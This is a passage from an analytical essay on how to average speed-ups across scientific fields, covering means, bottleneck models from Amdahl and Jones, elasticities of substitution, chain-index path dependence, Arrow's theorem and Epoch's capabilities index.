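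For many countries, switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean makes little difference. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* gives the example of Benin, which scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean is 0.515 and the arithmetic mean would be 0.525. These are close because Benin's highest score is only 1.6 times its lowest. The choice of mean matters more for the five fields, where the fastest is 50 times as fast as the slowest.

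The new formula placed very little value on longevity in the poorest countries. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that in Zimbabwe an extra 52 cents of income per person per year would more than offset the effect on the index of losing a year of life expectancy. In the richest countries, it would take about $9,000. The implied value of a year of life was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times higher. Switching to the geometric mean had lowered this value in all but eight of 169 countries.

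Zimbabwe's result was so extreme because its income, $176 per person, was barely above the $163 that UNDP counted as zero. When one component of a geometric mean is close to zero, a small rise in it can outweigh a large fall in another, and gains in the others hardly raise the mean. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, quotes Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to match the next lowest HDI, that of the Democratic Republic of Congo.

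Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, agreed that perfect substitution had been a flaw in the old formula, but argued that UNDP could have fixed it with a different index, proposed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings of countries.

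Anand recommends returning to the arithmetic mean, partly on ethical grounds. With that mean, an extra year of life adds the same amount to the index in every country, while with the geometric mean it adds less where people are poor or have little schooling. Anand also disputes UNDP's claim that the new formula wouldn't let changes in any component "go unnoticed". If a country scores 0.5 for health, 0.4 for education and 0 for income, its geometric mean is 0. Raising health to 0.8 leaves it at 0, although the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

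UNDP has kept the geometric mean, but its education score is an arithmetic mean of the average schooling of adults and the schooling that children can expect. UNDP wants these to be perfect substitutes because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to enrol all their children.

Anyone building an index of science would have to make the same choice within each field. Suppose theoretical physics has a speed-up of 20 and experimental physics has not sped up. With equal weights, the speed-up for physics is 10.5 by the arithmetic mean, 4.5 by the geometric mean and 1.9 by the harmonic mean. Whoever produces a single figure for physics has therefore chosen an average, perhaps without noticing, before physics enters the index.

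Ravallion's check on an index also works for the five fields. With equal weights and an arithmetic mean, one extra baseline year of particle physics is worth one extra baseline year of mathematics. With the geometric mean it is worth about 50, and with the harmonic mean about 2,500, because mathematics is moving 50 times as fast. If mathematics slowed to a speed-up of 10, the value under the geometric mean would drop from 50 to 10, even if particle physics had not changed. Anyone who prefers the geometric mean because it is fairer to slow fields should be willing to defend these exchange rates.

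A field that stops completely causes the same problem as a country with an income score of zero. If particle physics slowed to a tenth of its baseline rate, the geometric mean of the five speed-ups would fall from 6.3 to 4.0. At a hundredth it would be 2.5, and at zero it would be zero, whatever happened in the other four fields. The harmonic mean and the minimum would also be zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that a century's worth of progress could arrive even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still is therefore incompatible with all three averages. With both fields at zero, the arithmetic mean of the five speed-ups would still be 15.

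## How far can slow fields hold back the whole?

That figure of 15 assumes that mathematics, computer science and materials science would keep their speed-ups, and that their results would keep their value, while biomedicine and particle physics stood still. Whether this is realistic depends on how much the fast fields need the slow ones.

Slow work can delay the benefits of a new dementia drug in three ways. The chemists designing it may have to wait for their own mouse experiments, which are a slow task within their field. They may also have to wait for cell biologists to work out what goes wrong in the brain, in which case a slow field is holding up a faster one. Finally, even if the chemists lose no time, the finished drug may do little good until researchers in another field invent a test that finds patients early enough.

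### Slow tasks within a field

Computer engineers have a rule for slow tasks called Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper by Gene Amdahl. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same reasoning to people who work with AI. In words, the law is:

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (share of work left alone + share accelerated ÷ speed-up of that share)

If AI does 90% of a job 100 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job runs 9.2 times faster. If AI does the 90% instantly, the job runs 10 times faster, and a better AI could exceed that only by taking over some of the remaining work. The overall speedup is a weighted harmonic mean of the speedups of the two parts, and it reaches this limit when one of them is infinite. For the same reason, Hebenstreit and colleagues' hypothetical biomedical project could not finish in less than the three months it spends waiting on biological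 processes.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. Liang mentions Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint that people with more computing power tend to take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. A mathematician with a very fast assistant might attempt fifty problems instead of one. Attempting more problems helps a field whose problems vary in how much slow work they need, because researchers can choose those that need little. It helps less when all of the field's work has to go through the same slow step.

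In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) gives a fuller model in which a research team divides a fixed budget among many tasks. People can do all of the tasks, and machines can do some of them. The team's rate of progress is a power mean of its output on each task, with a negative exponent, so the tasks with the lowest output count most. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the exponent, which determines how strong the bottlenecks are.

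If machines become 1% more productive, progress speeds up by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD figures, so Jones often takes the machines' share to be one-third. If this rule also held for large improvements, machines that were a million times more productive would make research 100 times faster. With an exponent of −1, the model gives a speedup of only about 2.25 times.

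Amdahl's law would give an even lower limit of 1.5, because two-thirds of the work would remain. Jones's limit is higher because the team can move its money. Once the machines' tasks cost almost nothing, the whole budget goes to the other tasks, which previously received two-thirds of it. Those tasks get 1.5 times as much money, which raises the limit from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25.

The table gives the limits when the exponent is −1 and machines become infinitely productive. The 50% row is an additional calculation from Jones's formula.

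| What machines can do | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks they do now become instant | 1.44 |
| All the tasks they do now become instant | 2.25 |
| They also take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| They also take over 50% of human tasks | 9 |
| They also take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

A tenfold speed-up is impossible in this model until machines take over about 53% of the tasks that people do now, however productive the machines are. Above that threshold, the productivity needed falls quickly as automation widens. Machines must become about 100 times more productive for a tenfold speed-up if they do 60% of the tasks, but only about 10 times if they do 80%. If bottlenecks are weaker (an exponent of −0.5), the threshold falls to about 30%.

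So the exponent matters a great deal. Jones takes −1 from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the exponent separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were apparently all below zero, with a median of about −1. But that study looked at how differences between the people on a team affected the result, and the same number may not apply when machines improve a millionfold. Jones also argues, more informally, that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

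This model fits what happened in 2026 fairly well. Jones expected very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all the work in those fields is thinking, and to have a modest effect on drug development and particle physics. The mathematical results of that autumn are what one would expect in a field where machines can do almost every task.

Jones adds that slow work can hold back progress twice, once within each field and again when the results of different fields are combined. Suppose mathematicians can do all their tasks 100 times faster, while drug researchers can do half of theirs 100 times faster and the rest no faster. If effort on each task stays fixed and the exponent is −1, drug research speeds up only twofold. The arithmetic mean of the two speedups is then 51. But if people need equal progress from both fields, the right average is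 the harmonic mean, which is 3.9, even though three-quarters of all the tasks run 100 times faster. Jones calls this the "double bottleneck" and gives health as an example. A person can die when any one of many organs fails, so a large gain in lifespan requires progress against many diseases.

### Slow fields that supply others

A field can also fall behind because the fields it learns from have fallen behind. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023), in *Bottlenecks*, looked for this effect in American industry to explain why productivity growth had been disappointing since the 1970s despite rapid advances in electronics and computing. They hypothesized that an industry needs complementary innovations from all its suppliers. For example, a carmaker with much better software but the same batteries may not be able to build a much better electric car.

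If that is right, the spread of progress among suppliers matters as well as the average. An industry whose two main suppliers both improve by 5% a year should do better than one whose suppliers improve by 10% and 0%. Acemoglu and colleagues measured the links between industries by their purchases from one another and their patent citations. They found that an industry's productivity and innovation grew more slowly when its suppliers' progress was more uneven. By their estimate, if the unevenness had stayed at its 1977–1987 level, productivity in American manufacturing would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007.

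This effect is large, and it would be a problem for any index that simply averages speed-ups. AI could raise the average while making progress so uneven that fields that build on others' results gain little. The centrality weights based on Liu and Ma's work would miss this too, because they depend only on shares of citations. But the evidence comes from industries, and it is hard to be sure that unevenness caused the slowdown. Scientific fields may also depend less on one another than a carmaker depends on its suppliers, since a researcher who lacks one piece of knowledge can often work on a different question.

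AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that one field can advance very quickly without transforming another that uses its results. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that laboratory methods would have needed about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. Benjamin Jones accepts that the gain was radical but says that it doesn't, on its own, speed up drug design very much, because drug developers need to know far more than a protein's shape. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AlphaFold's biggest contributions are probably still to come, as researchers learn to use it. Both views could be right, in which case drug design has gained little so far partly because researchers are still learning to use AlphaFold.

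The damage a stalled field does depends on how much other fields rely on it. Mathematicians and computer scientists seem to draw little on medicine or high-energy physics, so they could probably keep making progress for a decade even if both fields stalled. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example is therefore quite plausible as far as the supply of knowledge goes, though it would be much less plausible if the stalled field were chip-making.

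### Results that people need together

Even if every fast field keeps up its pace, its results may lose value while the slow fields stand still. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another. Suppose σ is 0.5 and mathematical results become 1% cheaper relative to medical ones. People then use only about 0.5% more mathematics relative to medicine, so mathematics takes a smaller share of their spending. If σ is above 1, the cheaper thing takes a larger share.

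When σ is the same between all fields and at all levels, the size of the whole is:

whole = (w₁ × x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + wₙ × xₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Each x is a field's level divided by its level at the start, and each w is the field's weight at the start. The formula is a power mean with an exponent of (σ−1)/σ. A σ of 0.5 gives the harmonic mean, and a σ close to 1 approximates the geometric mean. When σ is near zero, only the field that has grown least counts. The choice between averages therefore depends on how well one field's results can make up for another's, which evidence could in principle show.

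Suppose that some fields make unlimited progress and the rest stand still. If σ is below 1, the whole still grows by only a limited amount:

greatest growth of the whole = (1 ÷ (1 − w))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here w is the combined starting weight of the fast fields. At a σ of 0.5, this is just 1 ÷ (1 − w).

| Starting weight of the fast fields | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
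| 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

In the five-field example, mathematics and computer science together have 40% of the weight under equal weights and 15% under the spending weights. At a σ of 0.5, unlimited progress in these two fields alone would make the whole 1.67 times as large under equal weights and 1.18 times as large under the spending weights. A tenfold gain would require unlimited progress in fields with 90% of the weight.

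A century of progress in a decade doesn't require a gain that large. If a century means a hundred years of growth at 1.25%, the whole has to grow 3.46-fold. At a σ of 0.5, that would take unlimited progress in fields with 71% of the weight, and at a σ of 0.3, about 94%. These figures assume that the slow fields make no progress. If those fields double over the decade, the limit on the whole doubles too.

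### Infinite software

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this formula to the American economy, treating it as a fixed set of tasks that people or machines can do. (This is Charles Jones, who co-wrote the study on whether ideas are getting harder to find, not Benjamin Jones.) Software makes up about 2% of GDP. If all the tasks it now performs became infinitely productive, output would rise by about 2% at a σ of 0.5, and by less than 1% at the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. At 0.3, unlimited productivity in cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP would raise output by less than a fifth.

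The software figure covers only what software already does. If cheap software also took over work that people do now, the share of the economy it could improve would rise well above 2%. Jones and Tonetti's history of American automation suggests that most of the benefit comes from machines taking over new tasks. They estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in TFP between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

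That estimate depends on knowing which tasks machines performed in each year. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them, which they call a "heroic measurement". Their case for a low σ has firmer support. Most studies find that the elasticity between labour and capital is below 1, and in this model σ must be lower still. The share of national income that goes to computers also suggests a low σ. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computers have become far more powerful and widespread.

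Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation helps people produce ideas, ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. In one simulation, machines keep improving at their past rate across the whole economy. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless there are tasks that only people can ever do.

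If machines could never do 5% of the tasks, unlimited productivity in the other 95% would raise output only 3.6-fold at a σ of 0.3. In the long run, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

These figures come from the March 2026 draft, and the results have changed a little between versions. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti put income in 2060 at 19% above trend instead of 13%. In the slides for Charles Jones's talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (May 2026), growth in the fast simulation reaches 13%. According to a July post on the blog Bayesian Investor, a newer version of the paper uses a σ of 0.2 and has growth reaching that rate by 2040. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation from Jones's published essay. In that calculation,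 AI replaces all cognitive labour, now counted as half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%, which the formula also gives at a σ of 0.2. The choice between the two simulations matters more than any of these revisions.

These forecasts are of income, and they may understate how fast science could move. In the model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the production of everything else, so tasks that are hard to automate in kindergartens and on building sites also slow the discovery of ideas. If AI can automate research well before it can automate those jobs, ideas should arrive sooner than in either simulation, though people might still have to wait for the benefits.

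### Is overall progress an average?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a few slow tasks can hold back everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that overall progress follows the average rate. The two views are compatible, though they seem to conflict, once we distinguish between small and large changes.

Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that in an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output by the size of the gain times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. The effect of many small gains is their sum, weighted by these shares. This holds however well the industries' products can replace one another, so for small changes the averaging argument is sound even if σ is low. Benjamin Jones's rule for small improvements in machines has the same form.

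Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, showed how the theorem fails for large changes. The weights are shares of spending, and a large gain changes them. When products are hard to replace, a fast-improving industry's products become cheaper and its share of spending falls, while the share of slow industries rises. They estimate that this shift towards slow industries reduced total American TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

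Two hypothetical fields show how quickly this can happen. They start with equal weights, σ is 0.5, and one field grows by 20% a year while the other grows by 1%.

| Years passed | Size of fast field | Size of slow field | Weight of fast field | Size of the whole | Growth of the whole in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.05 | 30% | 1.5 | 6.0% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.10 | 15% | 1.9 | 3.5% |
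| 20 | 38.3 | 1.22 | 3% | 2.4 | 1.5% |

At the start, the whole grows at roughly the average of the two fields' rates. After twenty years, the fast field is still growing at the same rate but has only 3% of the weight, and growth of the whole has fallen from about 10% to under 2%. The whole has reached 2.4 times its starting size, compared with 6.8 times if both fields had kept a weight of one-half.

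Suppose both fields used to grow by 1% a year. With constant weights, each decade brings about 97 baseline years of progress, so the claim of a century in a decade is nearly true. With weights that follow spending, the first decade brings 63 years and the second only 23, although each field's growth rates are the same under both weightings. The chain index used for GDP would give the lower figures.

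MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this effect, which occurs when people don't buy much more as prices fall, in their footnote about TFP. Elsewhere in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they cite American farming, which made huge gains in the twentieth century and now produces less than 1% of GDP. Their claim that mathematics, computer science and similar fields could deliver a century of progress by themselves therefore depends on the further assumption that these fields would keep most of their weight while advancing much faster than the rest.

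In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar assumption about slow tasks. They divide research into thinking and physical work, with weights of 70% and 30%, and combine the two with a formula in which σ is 1, so enough thinking can always make up for a lack of physical work. A ten-million-fold rise in thinking raises total research effort almost 80,000-fold, even if nobody builds a new laboratory. If σ were 0.5, the same rise in thinking would increase research effort by no more than 3.3 times, and technology would advance only about 2.5 times faster. A tenfold speed-up would then require physical work to expand more than sixfold.

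They also consider whether researchers must run some experiments one after another. They describe a model in which each doubling of research effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. In this model, a ten-million-fold rise in effort brings TFP growth to 19.6% a year, only a little above the 15% they would count as a tenfold speed-up. They concede that "the case no longer seems clear", especially because their calculation leaves out the tendency for ideas to get harder to find. They still conclude overall that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

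### Can fast fields get round the slow ones?

Their confidence comes partly from the ways researchers could avoid bottlenecks. Simulations could replace many physical experiments, for example in materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body. Scientists could also learn more from data they already have. And if experiments were the scarce resource, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the best ones and analysing the results.

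Replacing experiments is the most powerful of these, because it turns slow work into fast work. At a σ of 0.5, raising the share of fast work from 50% to 90% lifts the limit from 2 times to 10 times. But a simulation is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. Where biologists don't understand a disease, somebody still has to do the experiments that would make a reliable simulation possible. Better experiments make each unit of slow work count for more. If good planning lets a laboratory learn as much from one trial as it used to from three, progress can be three times faster with the same equipment.

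Another response is to move people and money into the slow fields. In Benjamin Jones's model, this raises the limit with an exponent of −1 from 1 ÷ (1 − w) to 1 ÷ (1 − w)², where w is the share of spending on the work that becomes instant. A tenfold gain then requires 68% of the work to become instant, rather than 90%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti. In their model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, but real companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Coey adds that AI may change how research itself works, such as by helping scientists find and combine earlier results, so a model fitted to past decades may not describe the next one.

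Bayesian Investor goes further, arguing that Jones and Tonetti's weak links should disappear once robots can do general physical work as well as people, because those links are tasks that need human labour. The post predicts such robots by about 2030 and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, but also that other limits, such as energy supply, will remain.

This argument is stronger for the economy than for science. With more money, people or robots, researchers could run more clinical trials at once and could probably recruit patients faster, but they couldn't make a five-year follow-up take less than five years. Reallocation should help a lot in fields delayed by a shortage of workers or equipment. Where the delay comes from the time bodies take to age or fall ill, researchers would need a different kind of evidence, such as a blood test that reliably predicts the outcome.

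There is also the question of whether economists' estimates of σ mean anything for such large changes. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses this for research on AI software, where the two inputs are thinking and the computing power for experiments. With equal weights and a fixed amount of computing power, unlimited thinking would speed up progress by at most:

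| σ | Exponent | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | No limit |

The estimates that Davidson has seen put the exponent between −1.2 and −0.15, so the limit could be anywhere from about 2 to 100. Most come from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, so using them to predict the effect of a millionfold change extends the formula far beyond what economists have tested. Most also measure what happens within a year or so. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful. The estimates also count additional workers, not workers who have become cleverer or think faster.

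Davidson also finds the implied limits hard to believe. Based on talks with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking, such as running smaller experiments and stopping bad ones early, Davidson thinks a limit below 10 is implausible. Davidson's best guess is an exponent between −0.2 and 0. In that range, bottlenecks hardly matter until the amount of thinking has grown about 100,000-fold.

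A commenter on the post pointed out that the computing power available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the labour devoted to them had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were hard to substitute for each other, labour should by now be a severe bottleneck and more computing power should be almost useless, yet AI companies keep buying more of both. Another commenter replied that computing power had also become much cheaper relative to wages, so companies would have used more of it per researcher even with a fairly low σ.

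Davidson found the first objection "pretty compelling" against the simplest version of the model. The objection is weaker if the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest AI systems. That number may even have fallen, because the largest systems have grown faster than the total supply of computing power. Redefining one input can therefore make a low σ plausible again, which suggests that the data don't yet settle whether σ is low.

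Even a firm answer for AI software would be of limited use for other sciences. Researchers who improve an algorithm can run more experiments on the same computers, but cancer researchers with a better theory still have to wait for mice to grow. The evidence also concerns two inputs to one kind of research, but for results that people need together, we would need an elasticity between whole fields, and nobody seems to have estimated one.

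Jones and Tonetti found a sign of low elasticity in the economy when computers' share of income fell as computers became more abundant. They could measure that share because computers have a price. An equivalent test for science would be whether people cared less about the next advance in mathematics, compared with the next one in medicine, after mathematics had progressed much faster. Research spending wouldn't show this reliably, since governments might cut the mathematics budget just because AI had made proofs cheap to produce.

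## Does a single rate exist, and what can be said without one?

Some conclusions about overall progress need neither an elasticity between fields nor an agreed set of weights. The median and every power mean lie between the smallest and largest numbers being averaged, whatever the weights. The five invented fields have speed-ups between 1 and 50, so each of these averages is also between 1 and 50. None of them could support a claim that science has sped up sixtyfold or that it has slowed down.

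The tenfold claim falls inside that range, so its truth depends on which average is used. The choice of average stops mattering only when every field is on the same side of the threshold. For example, if the slowest field had sped up 12 times, every average would be at least 12 and the claim would be true, while if the fastest had sped up only 8 times, no average could reach 10 and the claim would be false.

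This rule applies to averages of speed-ups. It can fail for a ratio of overall growth rates in two periods if the weights differ between the periods. Suppose that computing used to advance by 10% a year and medicine by 1%, and that both rates have since doubled, to 20% and 2%. With half the weight on each field, overall growth used to be 5.5% a year. If computing's weight has since fallen to 10%, overall growth is now 3.8%. Science seems to have slowed by almost a third, although both fields are advancing twice as fast. Using the same weights for both periods avoids the problem.

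### When one index is enough

Economists know fairly precisely when a single index is possible. *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* (Samuelson and Swamy, 1974) studies when an index gives the same answer whichever situation is the reference.

The difficulty is easiest to see with prices. Suppose a poor household spends 60% of its money on food and a rich one spends 15%. If food prices double and other prices stay the same, the poor household needs 60% more money to buy what it bought before, while the rich one needs 15% more. No single inflation figure is right for both, even if they have the same tastes, in the sense that each would spend as the other does if they swapped incomes.

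One figure is enough only if households at every income divide their spending in the same proportions when they face the same prices. Economists call such preferences homothetic. The equivalent condition for science is that the relative value of progress in two fields can depend on how far one is ahead of the other, but not on how advanced both are. The constant-σ formula in the discussion of bottleneck fields meets this condition, so it gives a single answer.

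Real spending doesn't seem to meet this condition. Oulton (2008), in *Chain indices of the cost-of-living and the path-dependence problem*, expresses it in terms of income elasticities, which measure the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1%. All of them would have to equal 1, so a household whose income rose by 10% would spend 10% more on bread, rent and holidays alike. Oulton calls this implausible. It seems no more plausible for science, since people who have cured most diseases may well care less about the next cure, and more about other kinds of knowledge, than people who have cured few.

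### Two routes to the same end

When the condition fails, a chain index's total can also depend on the order in which fields advance, even if they all end at the same levels.

Suppose that mathematics and medicine both quadruple in a decade, and that an index updates its weights continuously. Medicine starts with 80% of the weight and mathematics with 20%. Medicine's weight falls steadily as it advances, reaching 40% when its level has quadrupled, which leaves mathematics with 60%. If mathematics advances first, it quadruples with 20% of the weight, which raises the index by 32%. If medicine advances first, mathematics quadruples with 60% of the weight, and the same advance raises the index by 130%.

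| Order of progress | Contribution of mathematics | Contribution of medicine | Total growth of the index | Baseline years at 1.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics first | 1.32 times | 2.30 times | 3.03 times | 89 |
| Both together | 1.74 times | 2.30 times | 4 times | 112 |
| Medicine first | 2.30 times | 2.30 times | 5.28 times | 134 |

Every row starts and ends the decade with the same mathematics and the same medicine, but only two of the rows count as a century of progress. The index also breaks the rule about averages. Both fields grew exactly fourfold, so any average of their total growth is 4, yet the chain index gives 3.03 or 5.28. This happens even though the index's growth rate at each moment is between those of the two fields.

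One stable set of preferences could produce all the weights in this example, so the routes can give different totals even when people are clear about what they want. The totals differ because the weights depend on how advanced medicine is. If the weights depended only on the ratio between the two fields, every route would give the same total.

The order matters in practice because AI seems to be speeding up mathematics before most of medicine. With weights like these, a chain index would give the smallest total when mathematics advances first. If medicine's weight instead rose as medicine advanced, the same order would give the largest total.

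Oulton's method stops a price index from depending on the route. It estimates how spending patterns change with income, then calculates the index for one fixed standard of living, which somebody has to choose. It needs only the income elasticities, not estimates of how people respond to prices, and Oulton applied it to 70 products. An index of science would require the same kind of choice, but science lacks the prices and household budgets that the method relies on.

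### Letting the fields vote

The valuations so far could all have come from one person, but a group that disagrees about the value of progress might prefer a method that needs no valuations, such as a vote. Each field's vote could be a ranking of several periods by how much progress the field made in them, and some rule could combine the rankings.

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, studied a closely related problem. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but that there is no single correct way to weigh these criteria. Two scientists could agree on all five criteria and every fact, and still rationally choose different theories. Okasha treated each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories. In the same way, fields can be treated as voters who rank periods, as in these invented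 rankings.

| | Most progress | Second | Least progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2020s | 1990s | 1950s |
| Physics | 1950s | 2020s | 1990s |
| Medicine | 1990s | 1950s | 2020s |

The 2020s rank above the 1990s in two of the three fields, and the 1990s rank above the 1950s in two. But the 1950s also rank above the 2020s in two. These majorities form a cycle, so they can't be used to rank the three decades.

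The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a different rule wouldn't solve the problem. With three or more periods, no rule for combining the fields' rankings can meet all four of his conditions. The rule must work for any set of rankings. If every field's ranking puts one period above another, the combined ranking must too. The combined order of any two periods must depend only on their order in each field's ranking. No single field's ranking may always determine the result.

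Majority voting works when there are only two periods, but a vote between this decade and an ordinary one could establish only that more fields have sped up than slowed down. To test a claim of tenfold compression, we would have to ask whether each field has sped up at least tenfold, which requires numbers and not just rankings. In the five-field example, the claim loses that vote by three to two. The largest multiple that would win is 5, the median speed-up.

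The economist Amartya Sen showed that numbers can also get around Arrow's theorem, but only if they allow some comparison between voters, which here are the fields. Measuring each field's gains precisely on its own scale isn't enough. Okasha points out that comparing percentage gains is enough, and that this is possible across different units if every scale has a true zero and no negative values. Rates of progress usually meet these conditions, so we can say that wheat breeders tripled their pace while chemists doubled theirs. The same kind of information led Ebert and Welsch to the weighted geometric mean.

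Some criteria allow only a ranking. Okasha doubts that anyone could measure differences in fruitfulness, and progress in mathematics may be similar. Stegenga, in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, a reply to Okasha's article of the same name, argues that richer information doesn't rescue theory choice. In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha responds that he and Stegenga largely agree, because richer information helps in some cases but not others.

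Where making the fields' numbers comparable does help, many rules satisfy Arrow's conditions, and the conditions don't favour any one of them. Okasha concludes that escaping Arrow's problem leads back to Kuhn's, in which there are too many acceptable rules instead of none. Choosing between weights and between averages is the same kind of problem.

### Does Arrow's theorem apply at all?

In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) objects to Arrow's condition that a rule must work for any set of rankings. A theory's fit depends on the data, but its simplicity doesn't. If one theory is simpler than another, it could hardly have been otherwise, so there is no reason to require a rule to handle the reverse order. In Morreau's model with seven theories and two criteria, the condition would require a rule to cover more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings, of which at most 511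 can occur.

Okasha accepted the point but not the conclusion, because versions of the theorem also hold for smaller sets of combinations. Morreau proves one of these versions and gives an example in which it limits the choice of theories. Okasha reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark for the case where one criterion is fixed and the other can vary. If there are no ties, an acceptable rule exists, but among any three theories, a single criterion alone decides at least one pair.

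Morreau's objection is weaker for an index of progress. How much mathematics advances in a decade depends on what mathematicians and their machines do, so a field's ranking of decades is more like fit with the data than like simplicity. An index designed before the results are in should also work for whatever results occur.

### Grades instead of rankings

*Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem 2026) proposes a method that requires less than full measurement. Scientists grade each theory on each criterion, using a shared scale such as Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair and Poor. Infinitely many rules for combining these grades satisfy a set of conditions similar to Arrow's. Boyer-Kassem recommends one called Majority Judgment, which gives each theory its median grade overall and breaks ties using the grades on either side of the median. This rule limits how far a mistaken or exaggerated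 grade can change the result.

Experts could grade each field's progress in the same way, without saying how many baseline years of progress it had made. The result would still depend on the weights. In Boyer-Kassem's example, an astronomer around 1600 grades Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories on three criteria. Ptolemy's theory ranks higher if the criteria count equally, but Copernicus's ranks higher if simplicity counts double.

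The order of the calculation can also change the result. In Boyer-Kassem's example, three scientists grade two theories on three criteria, and the same grades can make either theory win. One wins if we first find each scientist's overall grade and then take the median across scientists, and the other wins if we first find the scientists' median on each criterion and then take the median across criteria. A panel grading fields would have to decide in advance whether to combine grades across experts or across fields first. It would also have to accept that a median ignores how far the extreme values are from the middle. In the five-field example, mathematics could speed up 500-fold instead of 50-fold and the median would still be 5.

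### Looking for a common factor

Statisticians can also take the weights from the data. If many measures tend to rise and fall together, one hidden quantity may explain most of their movement. Psychologists use this idea to summarise scores on different mental tests as an IQ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each AI model's scores on many benchmarks into one number.

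The index assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty:

expected score = S(slope of the test × (capability of the model − difficulty of the test))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score about 88%, and a model one unit below it about 27%. Epoch finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as their tests overlap enough.

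The zero and unit of Epoch's index are arbitrary. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then 150 after changing the scale. It therefore makes no sense to say that one model is twice as capable as another. We can still calculate a speed-up, because the zero and unit cancel when we divide one rate of increase by another. A similar index for science could in principle test a compression claim.

The result would depend on the assumed curve, however. On every test with a slope of 1, the formula treats a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Other curves may fit the scores about as well and give different distances between models. If we assume only that more capable models score higher, the scores rank the models without showing how far apart they are. People also write new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so part of any apparent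 acceleration may come from changes in the tests.

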